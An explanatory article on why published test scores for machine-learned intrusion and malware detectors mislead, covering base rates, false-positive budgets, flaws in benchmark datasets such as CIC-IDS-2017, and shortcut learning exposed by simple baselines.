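# How evaluations of machine-learned cyber defences mislead when attackers adapt and data drift

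## What does a detector's test score claim?

An intrusion detector monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when the activity looks like an attack. A malware detector labels files, such as programs or documents, as malicious or benign. Research on automated intrusion detection dates from about 1980. Early systems relied on simple statistics or on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that experts write and must keep up to date. Machine learning was expected to reduce that work, because a program could use many recorded examples to derive a rule for telling hostile activity from normal activity.

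Such detectors often score above 99% in published tests, yet security teams have been slow to rely on them. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public collections of network traffic in *Network Intrusion Datasets*. They note that only a fraction of network-monitoring teams used machine learning in the early 2020s, when it already featured in most of the research. Much of the gap between test scores and adoption comes from what the 99% is a percentage of and whose data the tests used.

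### From packets and files to an alarm

Data cross a network in packets, small blocks that each carry the addresses of sender and recipient. Most detectors read records of grouped packets rather than individual packets. A program called a flow exporter groups packets that share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol, and writes a single record, called a flow, for each group. A basic flow record holds the start time, the duration, the number of packets and bytes, and a few control flags. Security researchers usually want more detail, and CICFlowMeter, the exporter that Goldschmidt and Chudá encountered most often, adds dozens of statistics. One dataset made with it has 84 features per flow. Flow records leave out the content of messages, so they work with encrypted traffic and stay small enough for busy links, but two quite different conversations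 can leave similar records.

The malware detectors discussed here examine a file without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 3.2 million files in which each Windows program is represented by a list of 2,568 numbers. Some of these come from the file's header, and some count how often each byte value occurs. Others record whether the file contains any of 76 telling text patterns, who signed it, and which errors occurred when a standard tool tried to read it.

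In both cases the detector usually gives each item a score, higher for more suspicious items. Someone sets a threshold, and every item that scores above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items, so the detector's performance depends on the threshold.

### Where the examples come from

Training and testing a detector both require labelled examples, which are hard to get for network traffic. Organisations cannot publish the addresses and message contents in their captured traffic, and removing them makes the data less useful. Labelling is even harder, because experts struggle to tell whether a given connection was hostile, infected machines send ordinary traffic as well as malicious traffic, and behaviour that is routine on one network may be alarming on another.

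Researchers mostly stage their data. They build a testbed, run scripts that imitate office workers browsing and reading mail, launch attacks from known machines at known times, and use that schedule to label the recorded traffic. Of the 89 datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá examined, 71% contain only emulated normal traffic, 17% contain only real normal traffic, and 19% contain real attacks. The network has fewer than 100 machines in 60% of cases.

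Malware researchers have plenty of real files, but they too lack a reliable way to tell which are malicious. Joyce and colleagues based their labels on VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a second scan a month or more after the file first appeared. They discarded the files in between.

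### Training, validation and test

Researchers usually divide the examples into three sets. The detector learns from the training set. Researchers then use the validation set to make choices such as which of several trained versions to keep and where to put the threshold. The test set should stay untouched until the end, and the published score comes from it alone.

A detector's test score predicts its performance in service only if the test examples resemble what it will meet there. Statisticians call this assumption i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every example, past or future, is drawn separately from the same unchanging source. Networks routinely violate it because traffic follows office hours, people install new applications, and networks differ between organisations. Researchers also often improvise the split between training and test data. Only 23%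 of the datasets in Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey come with a ready-made split, so different teams divide the same data differently and then compare results that were measured on different test sets.

Thresholds should be examined more closely than they usually are. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine detectors that work on provenance graphs, which are records of which processes on a computer touched which files and connections. A common rule in that field sets the threshold at the highest score that any benign validation item received. If there are N such items and the test data come from the same source, a new benign item exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(N + 1). The false-positive rate then depends on the amount of validation data, and nobody has chosen it. When Moon and colleagues reduced one detector's validation data without changing the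 model or its test scores, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

### Precision and the rarity of attacks

Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and the F1 score combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1 (their harmonic mean, which sits close to the lower of the two). Recall and the false-positive rate each look at only one kind of item, hostile or benign, so they do not depend on how many of each there are. Precision does, and heavily. If b is the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

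precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

On a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 99 of the malicious flows. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 benign flows, which is 9,999 false alarms. The table compares that day with a balanced test set, a kind common in research, using the same detector for both.

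| | Balanced test set | One day of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items | 10,000 | 100 |
| Benign items | 10,000 | 999,900 |
| True alarms | 9,900 | 99 |
| False alarms | 100 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99% | just under 1% |
| F1 score | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99% in both columns. It doesn't help here, because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on the day's traffic. For half its alarms to be genuine, the detector could raise only about 99 false ones. That would require a false-positive rate near 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower than its current rate.

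Stefan Axelsson made this point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He first described a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each touching ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms were genuine. With 70% recall, the figure was 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 10,000 lowers it to about 17% by the formula above, even with perfect recall.

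Axelsson acknowledged that his assumptions about traffic were guesses, and he found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms. He relied instead on research into operators of power stations and other plants, which suggested that people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. His prediction that the ratio of intrusions to records would not improve, because faster computers generate more records but not more intrusions, has held up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations centre, where analysts handle alarms. About one in 10,000 of its daily alerts was linked to a true attack, even though a detector had already flagged every alert as suspicious.

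A more practical measure of a detector's performance is the recall it achieves within an alert budget, the number of false alarms a day that analysts can handle. That number varies a good deal. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security operations, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, while noting other reports of well over ten thousand. The detector in the table would by itself generate ten times as many alerts a day as those largest organisations receive. To stay within a budget of ten false alarms a day on that network, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

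The same false-positive rate can also mean quite different workloads, depending on how often a detector makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the example of an industrial plant detector that decides once every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At that frequency, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 29 false alarms a day, and a 0.1% rate produces about three. Setting a daily budget for false alarms does not guarantee that a detector will stay within it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which measures recall within a budget of ten false positives a day, a threshold fixed in advance kept most of the recall but exceeded the budget slightly on average and by more on some days.

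In the headline result of EMBER2024, a standard model trained on 52 weeks of files caught 94.48% of the malware from the following 12 weeks, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Half of the test files were malicious. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

### Three ways for a good score to mislead

Anyone who knows the base rate can use the formula above to account for the rarity of attacks when interpreting a score. Three other problems are harder to correct from the published number. The test data may differ from what the detector meets in use, because it came from a testbed or because the malicious and benign examples came from different places. The world may change after training, so that even a fair test goes out of date. Attackers may also study the detector and alter their attacks until the alarms stop. Better data collection addresses the first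 problem but not the second. Fresh training data can keep up with change, but even a recent recorded test set contains no attackers who were trying to evade this particular detector.

EMBER2024 illustrates how well a good average score can hide poor performance on hard cases. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had at first missed, and tested their model on these together with the usual benign files. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, dropped from 0.997 on the original test to 0.572. Part of the drop is due to the base rate again, since malware was much scarcer in the second test. But rarity cannot explain all of it, because the model scored 0.899 on malware from families absent from the training data, which was scarcer still.

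*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) has the fullest list of what goes wrong. It describes ten pitfalls, from collecting the data to deploying the detector.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real mix of traffic or files |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the "known answers" are wrong or change later |
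| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice, such as test data or data from the future (temporal leakage) |
| Spurious correlations | The detector relies on a shortcut, for example the address range from which all the staged attacks came |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test set |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody checks whether a much simpler method does as well |
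| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides what matters in use, as accuracy does when attacks are rare |
| Base-rate fallacy | Readers or authors interpret a low false-positive rate without regard to how many benign items there are |
| Lab-only evaluation | The detector never leaves the laboratory, and the authors do not discuss what that implies |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test leaves out attackers who target the detector itself |

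Some of these mistakes are easy to make without noticing. Data snooping often happens during preparation, when researchers compute statistics over the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets. Other mistakes come from decisions that look reasonable, such as removing items with uncertain labels from test data. Arp and colleagues advise against this because the remaining items are no longer a fair sample. A detector in service also has to judge files like the undecided ones that Joyce and colleagues discarded.

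Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years to find out how common the pitfalls are. Two reviewers read each paper independently and gave it the benefit of the doubt when they could not settle a question. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluation and inappropriate measures each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

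The reviewers chose the 30 papers as representative rather than at random, so the percentages describe good work in the field and may not hold for the whole field. The percentages also show how often pitfalls occur, not how much they inflate scores. The reviewers contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and the 49 who replied largely accepted the findings, conceding an average of 2.77 pitfalls in their own papers. Of these 49, 77% said the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers, and 46% said it is easy to avoid.

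Later surveys have found similar problems. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025) covers 35 papers from leading venues, of which 20 faced limited or biased training data, 14 concept drift and 6 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the detector. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, including Arp, 2025) gives a new list of nine pitfalls for research on large language models in security. All 72 papers it reviewed from 2023 and 2024 had at least one pitfall, and they discussed only 15.7% of the instances. Data leakage was present or likely in 65% of the papers. More than half of these cases were classed as "likely", typically because the test data were already public when the model's developers gathered its training text.

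Code audits find problems that a reader of the paper would miss. Moon and colleagues found that four of their nine detectors used the answers in the test set to choose a model or a threshold. The published precision of ThreaTrace, one of the four, is 93.8% on a standard recording. Seven of its 994 alarms there were on items labelled as part of the attack, which is a precision of 0.7% by the ordinary definition. The published figure is higher because its scoring rule gives credit for alarms within two links of a labelled item in the graph.

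There is still little evidence from actual use. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had been tried in production or in the field. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, finds limited support for applying any benchmark result to a live company network, because nearly all the work he reviewed used benchmark, simulated or laboratory data. The best-scoring algorithm also varies between benchmark studies. One comparison in his review puts random forests, which combine many decision trees, at 99.9% accuracy and neural networks at 98%, while two others each rank a different type of neural network first. Le attributes this to differences in how the studies split, balanced and measured their data, which he says change the score by more than the margins between the algorithms.

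## What is wrong with the network traffic used as a benchmark?

Researchers mostly test network detectors on a handful of public recordings, so a mistake in one recording can affect hundreds of papers. Errors occurred at every step in making the most widely used datasets, from staging the attacks and capturing the packets to building the flows and labelling them. Few users noticed, because detectors still scored well.

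### The DARPA recordings and their descendants

The first large comparison of intrusion detectors took place in 1998, with a second round in 1999. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for it, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran it. Privacy concerns ruled out real traffic, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base and mixed scripted attacks into scripted everyday use. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round. Eight sites took part, the attacks covered 58 types, and the background traffic imitated a government site with hundreds of users. The paper reports fewer than ten false alarms a day.

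That figure applies to a real network only if the simulated everyday traffic sets off alarms as often as real traffic would. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), found no sign in the published record that anyone had checked this. He wrote mainly about the 1998 round, but thought many of its problems remained in 1999. Real internet traffic contains a lot of what he calls "crud": oddly fragmented packets, data that change when resent, and storms of packets from badly written software that look just like a flooding attack. As far as he could tell, the simulated traffic had none of it.

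The base's network also carried very little traffic. On four training days that McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with around 500 for one university building with about 100 workstations. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a low daily count is easier to achieve on such a quiet network.

McHugh had similar doubts about the attacks. The laboratory injected roughly equal numbers of probes (scans for weak points) and of attacks such as taking over an administrator's account, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity in practice. A detection rate averaged over that mix was unlikely to hold in the field. The attacks also hit very few machines. In the 1998 test, 45 of them targeted one computer, 28 a second and 12 a third, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring almost every other address, though McHugh accused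 nobody of doing so. On whether any of this mattered, he answered "perhaps and perhaps not", and he put the burden of proof on the experimenters, who had published no pilot study.

In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan, who had earlier tested their own detectors on the 1999 DARPA recordings, reported a flaw in the data. It involved the time-to-live value, a counter that the sending machine sets and each router reduces by one. Hostile packets had a value of 126 or 253, while nearly all ordinary packets had 127 or 254. The simulation had produced this difference, and a detector that learned it would have caught attacks without learning anything else about them.

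The organisers of a 1999 data-mining contest, the KDD Cup, processed the packets of the 1998 evaluation into a table (KDnuggets, 2007). Each connection became a row of 41 features, so people could work on intrusion detection with a statistics package and without handling packets. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (network intrusion detection systems), thinks the organisers probably never intended the table as a lasting benchmark, and notes that no paper describes its contents. A revised version, NSL-KDD, dropped redundant records and gave more weight to those that were hard for 21 baseline algorithms to classify. Neither change fixed the flaws in the simulated traffic. Researchers still use both tables as benchmarks, although the attacks target systems such as Windows NT and much of the background traffic uses protocols that have fallen out of use.

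### CIC-IDS-2017, from staged attack to label

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity designed CIC-IDS-2017 to answer such criticism. Its testbed ran for five days in July 2017, with software agents that imitated recorded human behaviour and attacks chosen from an industry report on the most common threats. The dataset contains 2.8 million flows in one benign class and 14 hostile ones. It and a larger 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, have together been cited more than 3,000 times. Most papers that used the 2017 dataset treated good scores as proof that the data were sound.

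Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), re-examined the raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that had converted the packets into flows. They found faults in the staging of the attacks and in later steps. The largest hostile class, with 230,124 flows, is a denial-of-service attack called DoS Hulk. According to Engelen and colleagues, the tool is supposed to exhaust a web server by making it hold each connection open for about two minutes. The version on the testbed instead asked the server to close each connection, and the server did. The attack therefore had no effect, and reprocessing the recordings cannot fix that.

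Packet capture also introduced duplicate packets into the files, as a group led by Lanvin found in 2022. Pekar and Jozsa (2024) repeated the cleaning in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity* and removed about 2.6 million duplicates from 56 million packets. The duplicates distort flow features, which are largely counts and averages over packets.

The most widespread error came from how CICFlowMeter built the flows. In TCP, the protocol that carries most web and mail traffic, each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished transmitting, and the connection ends only when both have done so. CICFlowMeter closed its record at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually just an acknowledgement and the second FIN, became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. Engelen and colleagues call these leftovers "TCP appendices". They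 make up 25.9% of the dataset, or roughly 730,000 flows, and an appendix labelled as a password-guessing attack contains only the end of a connection. The program also ignored RST packets, which abort a connection. In some cases it swapped the sender and receiver of the next flow, which could then be mislabelled as benign because the labelling depended on direction.

Any flow between an attacking machine and a victim during the published time of an attack was labelled with that attack's name, whatever it contained. The published times were imprecise, and the rule also labelled connections that carried no attack. Most flows in the web password-guessing and cross-site scripting (planting hostile code in a web page) classes transfer no data from the attacker. In the botnet class, two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach their controller were refused. Engelen and colleagues moved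 such flows to a new category, "attempted". The web password-guessing class shrank from 1,365 flows to 151, cross-site scripting from 679 to 27, and the botnet class from 2,208 to 738.

The published table gives the number of attempted flows as 447,362, which cannot be right because the hostile classes lost only 9,103 flows in total at that step. The benign class had shrunk by exactly 447,362 flows one step earlier, when the appendices were rejoined to their connections, so the figure was probably entered in the wrong row.

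The labelling rule could also miss attacks. In Thursday's traffic, Lanvin's group found a port scan, in which one machine tries many ports on others, that nobody had labelled as an attack. The scan accounts for 64,185 flows in their version of the data, while the original dataset has only 2,216 flows labelled hostile for that whole day. The corrected version by Engelen and colleagues still counted the scan as benign.

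Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended an earlier audit of CIC-IDS-2017 to its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, and found errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both datasets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity had never released its labelling code, so they reverse-engineered it, corrected it and published it with a rebuilt dataset. They argue that these errors call into question the findings of many papers that relied on the data.

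### Do the corrections change the results?

Pekar and Jozsa doubt that the effect is so large. They trained a random forest on five versions of CIC-IDS-2017: the original, the corrections by Engelen's and Lanvin's groups, and two versions they built with their own flow exporter, NFStream. Accuracy was high on all five. They could not confirm the substantial improvements that the two groups had reported, and they describe the algorithm as resilient to flawed data. If nothing else complicates this finding, years of results on the original data may still be valid.

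Engelen and colleagues, who also used a random forest, had published scores for each class before and after each correction, and these show the limits of that resilience.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, final | F1, original | F1, appendices rejoined | F1, empty flows relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
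| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| SQL injection (hostile database commands) | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy over all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy could hardly have changed, because botnet flows make up only 0.07% of the original dataset. The detector found only 45% of those flows. Three noisy attacks, DoS Hulk, the port scan and a distributed denial-of-service attack, supply 93% of all hostile flows, so even an average over the hostile flows alone mostly measures how well the detector handles those three.

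The size of these gains also calls for some caution. The test set held a quarter of each class, which left three flows for SQL injection and about seven for cross-site scripting, too few for a stable score. The botnet result is much firmer, with about 185 test flows, but part of the rise comes from labelling refused connections to the controller as benign in the corrected data. Engelen and colleagues defend this because a detector that judges each flow in isolation cannot tell a refused botnet connection from any other refused connection. A security team might still want to know about these attempts, since a machine that keeps trying to reach a botnet controller is infected even if the controller refuses the connection.

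On the original data, the classifier used RST packets as a sign of botnet traffic, so it was recognising failed connections. On the corrected data, the absence of RST packets became an important sign instead. The F1 score of 0.99 is therefore evidence that the corrected botnet flows are easy to separate on this testbed, but much weaker evidence about botnets elsewhere. Rejoining the appendices (the middle column of scores) lowered the botnet score from 0.60 to 0.53, so the classifier had been getting some of its correct answers from leftover packets.

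Pekar and Jozsa's results vary most on the Thursday, when the web attacks and the infiltration took place. Recall that day was low on the original data and on Engelen's version, and higher on Lanvin's. This is at least partly because Lanvin's version labels the port scan, which then makes up 99.7% of the day's hostile flows, and port scans are easy to detect. The label doesn't fully explain the difference, because one of the two NFStream versions also labels the scan and still had low recall.

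They also raise a fair objection to the corrections themselves. Commercial flow exporters usually close a record at the first FIN or RST, so a deployed detector will encounter leftovers of this kind. Data without them follow TCP correctly but differ from what real equipment produces. The repaired CICFlowMeter also has a new fault: it marks a finished flow for removal but keeps adding packets to it, so a single record sometimes contains more than 100 FIN or RST flags. In Engelen's version of the Wednesday data, 22% of the attack flows have more than two RST packets, against 0.8% of the benign ones. A classifier could use that difference as a shortcut, although Pekar and Jozsa found that theirs seldom relied much on these flags.

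They conclude that a random forest will find some regularity that separates the labels, whether or not the flows describe the traffic correctly, so a high score can hide bad data. Simpler methods hid less. Results varied more between versions for decision trees, and most for naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent of the others. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because corrections barely change the score that most papers report but greatly change the results for the quiet attacks that a security team has most trouble finding by other means.

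### Six faults that recur across datasets

To find out whether the flaws in CIC-IDS-2017 were peculiar to it, Flood audited seven well-cited datasets, partly in joint work with Engelen. They were the two Canadian datasets; their 2012 forerunner, ISCX 2012; UNSW-NB15, whose makers generated its attacks with a commercial traffic generator; ToN_IoT and Bot-IoT, both staged on networks that include household and industrial sensors; and CTU-13, which records traffic from machines deliberately infected with bots. He grouped the flows of more than 65 attack classes by size and destination, then traced a sample from each group back to the raw packets to see what the traffic was actually doing. He described six "bad design smells", borrowing the term from software engineering, where a "smell" is a sign of bad design that calls for a closer look.

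| Smell | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | An attack repeats almost unchanged | The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 all request one web page, so 97% of the flows return about 11,595 bytes, a size that no benign flow has |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to how the attack works separates it from benign traffic | Protocol and time-to-live values alone separate hostile from benign flows in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy |
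| Unclear ground truth | A label covers traffic with no evident link to the attack | The "Generic" class of UNSW-NB15, which its makers define by attacks on ciphers, consists mostly of routine lookups of internet names |
| Wrong labels | The label is false | CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 labels whole stages of its infiltration attack as benign |
| Traffic collapse | The attack failed, so its flows are all alike | The FTP password-guessing attack in CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 was aimed at a closed port |
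| Artificial diversity | Network or recording faults make identical events look different | More than 34% of TCP traffic in Bot-IoT is retransmission, against 3% at most on ordinary networks |

The time-to-live value already distinguished attacks from ordinary traffic in the DARPA data, sixteen years before UNSW-NB15 appeared. In UNSW-NB15 it seems to indicate a machine's operating system, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received ordinary traffic.

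Artificial diversity, such as random noise from a poor network, makes an easy detection task look like a hard one that a clever method has nearly solved. A detector that scored exactly 100% would make most researchers suspicious, but the noise keeps the score slightly lower. In the Heartbleed class of CIC-IDS-2017 (Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software), 72.7% of the flows have the same value for the amount of data the attacker sent. After Flood corrected the recording faults, all of them had the same value.

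To measure how common the smells are, Flood devised automatic checks and ran them on 68 attack classes. One check trains a random forest on a single feature at a time and records the best F1 score. In 38 of the 68 classes, the best feature scored 0.95 or more, usually with little connection to the attack. In the 2018 data, for example, one TCP setting that the attacker's machine sends when it opens a connection identifies the DoS Hulk attack almost perfectly. In the 2017 data, which has an attack of the same name, a classifier trained on that setting gets every Hulk flow wrong.

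Flood ran four of his checks on a collection of mostly real-world anomaly-detection datasets from other fields, and they flagged problems about a third as often as in the network datasets. This suggests that staged network traffic is unusually easy to classify, but the checks are rules of thumb, some of the manual judgements are subjective, and Flood did not ask the datasets' makers to confirm his findings. One check, which treats traffic to certain background services as suspect, wrongly flagged about 20% of the flows it was applied to in CTU-13, where the bots do use those services.

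These faults matter more when researchers don't check for them. Flood reviewed 38 papers from leading security, networking and data-mining venues that used the seven datasets, and found evidence in only three that the researchers had inspected the raw packets. None of the researchers seemed aware that some of the attacks in their data had failed. Several papers used models more elaborate than the data could justify. Flood also examined four published methods in detail, re-running some and comparing others with much simpler alternatives, and concluded that the datasets' faults may have affected the results of all four.

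Generating attack traffic under more varied conditions can remove some of the repetition. Flood generated new Hulk traffic over 60 combinations of web page size and network speed, where the original had one. The class's similarity score fell from 0.98 to 0.62, where 1 means that practically every sampled pair of flows is identical. He recommends that researchers also test a detector on attack classes or datasets that it did not train on, because randomly splitting one repetitive recording puts near-copies of the same flows in both the training and test sets.

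### More datasets, and more copies of the old ones

Researchers have long blamed these problems on a shortage of data, but Goldschmidt and Chudá, who surveyed 89 datasets, argue that plenty now exists and that researchers are largely unaware of it and of how to handle it. Newer datasets still have some of the older problems. Several rely on CICFlowMeter, and any that used an uncorrected version will have split connections in the same way. Some datasets have 10 to 15 features per flow and others more than 100, so a detector built for one often cannot run on another. Few dataset makers publish the code that extracted the features or attached the labels, which was the obstacle Liu and colleagues had to work around. Hulk is also not the only ineffective attack. Catillo and colleagues, cited by Goldschmidt and Chudá, found that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets would not achieve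 their purpose or assume unrealistic server settings.

The choice of dataset file is also a problem. Many researchers now download traffic data from Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload a dataset. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a position paper, reviews a few of the intrusion datasets there and finds severe problems, including uncertainty about where the data came from. It argues that almost none of the recent detection research can be compared or reproduced, so nobody can tell how much progress deep learning has brought. A few datasets are too little evidence for so broad a claim, but the basic difficulty is easy to confirm from CIC-IDS-2017. The Thursday recording contains 222, 2,216, about 64,000 or 71,480 hostile flows, depending on which of the five versions compared by Pekar and Jozsa a paper used.

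## What did detectors trained on that traffic learn?

A detector trained on a flawed recording can score well by learning the flaws, which researchers call shortcut learning. The usual test does not catch this because the test flows come from the same recording as the training flows and contain the same flaws. If one machine launched every attack in a capture, a rule that flags that machine's address will score perfectly on both training and test data but catch nothing on any other network. Although the danger is well known, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, report that researchers still submit manuscripts for peer review in which they give the detector every available feature without considering which ones reveal the attacker.

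Researchers have looked for shortcuts by checking whether a much simpler model fitted to the same data does as well, removing a feature that shouldn't matter, or running the trained detector on traffic from a different network.

### Much simpler detectors

LUCID is a widely cited detector of distributed denial-of-service attacks. It takes ten measurements from each of the first ten packets of a flow and passes the 100 values to a convolutional neural network. Flood repeated LUCID's data preparation on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS-2017. For comparison, he reduced the same ten packets to three numbers (total TCP size, total packet size and duration) and gave those to a random forest. Both detectors reached an F1 score of 0.997, with recall of 0.9988 for LUCID and 0.9985 for the forest.

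Three numbers were enough because nearly all the replies to these attacks had the same size. Most of the flows that the two detectors got wrong were failed attempts to open a connection. When Flood removed these, the random forest made no mistakes, so the last 0.3% had not been hard cases that a better network might have solved. He does not judge LUCID in more realistic settings, where its extra detail might be justified, but the published experiments could not show whether it was.

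Arp and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Kitsune, a detector designed for devices with little computing power. Kitsune computes 115 features for every packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and reproduce unfamiliar data poorly. A thirteenth autoencoder combines their output. The test recording covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine household devices, one of which becomes infected with the Mirai botnet after 74 minutes.

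The simple baseline was the boxplot method, a standard way to spot outliers. Arp and colleagues counted packets in a sliding ten-second window and computed the quartiles of those counts on clean traffic. They then flagged any window whose count was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile or below the lower one.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Recall with no false positives |
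|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Packet count alone | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Packet counts did so well because the infection floods this small network and the benign traffic appears to stop when the attack begins. Arp and colleagues say that the boxplot method would not necessarily catch Mirai in the wild, where the infection would be a tiny share of the traffic, and that Kitsune may well detect other attacks. They argue that an experiment without such a baseline cannot justify using thirteen neural networks.

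In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested OneR ("one rule"), a model that checks only whether one feature is above or below a certain value. They first removed duplicates and features already known to leak the answer from 17 security datasets, 14 of them network traffic. They then fitted one rule to each remaining feature and averaged the rules that had any predictive power.

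On USB-IDS-1, a 2021 collection of denial-of-service attacks recorded against various defences, a single comparison on the initial TCP window size scored 0.999. This feature is the amount of data the sender's machine reports it can accept when a connection opens. On the corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017 by Engelen's group, the averaged rules scored between 0.97 and 1.0 for every attack type, so repairing the labels and flows had not made the traffic hard to classify.

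The rules did no better than chance on CTU-13 and on CIDDS-001, another staged dataset. D'hooge and colleagues conclude that no method could do well on either with so few features and so much overlap between hostile and benign values, but this seems too strong for CTU-13, where Flood's single-feature random forests reached an F1 score of at least 0.8 for most of the botnets. The forests may have done better because they can pick out a narrow band of values in the middle of a range, which a single cut cannot do, and because Flood tested each botnet separately.

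More varied data also made the task harder. When D'hooge and colleagues pooled the distributed denial-of-service attacks from three Canadian datasets, their rules scored 0.84, compared with a near-perfect score on the corrected 2017 recording alone.

Detectors trained on this traffic need few examples, which also suggests that the data is repetitive. D'hooge and colleagues lost very little performance on the largest datasets when they trained on 1% of the flows, or even 0.1%, and tested on the rest. Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, trained a standard neural network on 1% of CIRA-CIC-DoHBrw-2020, a dataset of encrypted lookups of internet names, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.93. They also found that most of the botnet traffic in CIC-IDS-2017 contains three packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes in a row. Searching for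 that sequence, without machine learning, found 88.57% of the botnet flows with a precision of 93.34%, although one lost packet would break the pattern on a real network.

### Taking away a suspect feature

A simple baseline's high score shows that a recording is easy to classify, but not whether the complex detector relies on the same feature as the baseline. Removing that feature and measuring again tests this more directly.

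Yan and colleagues tested LUCID on the encrypted-lookup data, in which attackers use tunnelling tools to hide other traffic inside the lookups. Three of LUCID's inputs distinguish malicious from benign traffic for reasons unrelated to tunnelling. Malicious flows often last more than 500 seconds, while most benign ones are far shorter. One of the tunnelling tools always uses a TCP window size of 501. The malicious and benign recordings also label the lowest network layer differently, because the malicious traffic was captured in a special Linux format. With these inputs, LUCID scored an F1 of 0.949 at a false-positive rate of 0.53%. When Yan and colleagues altered or removed them, the F1 score fell below 0.5 and the false-positive rate rose above 1%.

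The first of those scores came from a detector trained on lookups from the Firefox browser and traffic from one tunnelling tool, then tested on lookups from Chrome and traffic from two other tools. Holding out whole tools made the test look demanding but did not expose the shortcuts, because one laboratory had recorded all the data in the same way.

Another detector in their comparison, SmartDetector, scored above 0.99 on the reorganised lookup data. It uses the length, direction and timing of packets, not the window size or the capture format. The score may reflect genuine skill, but the difference in duration would also show up in packet timing.

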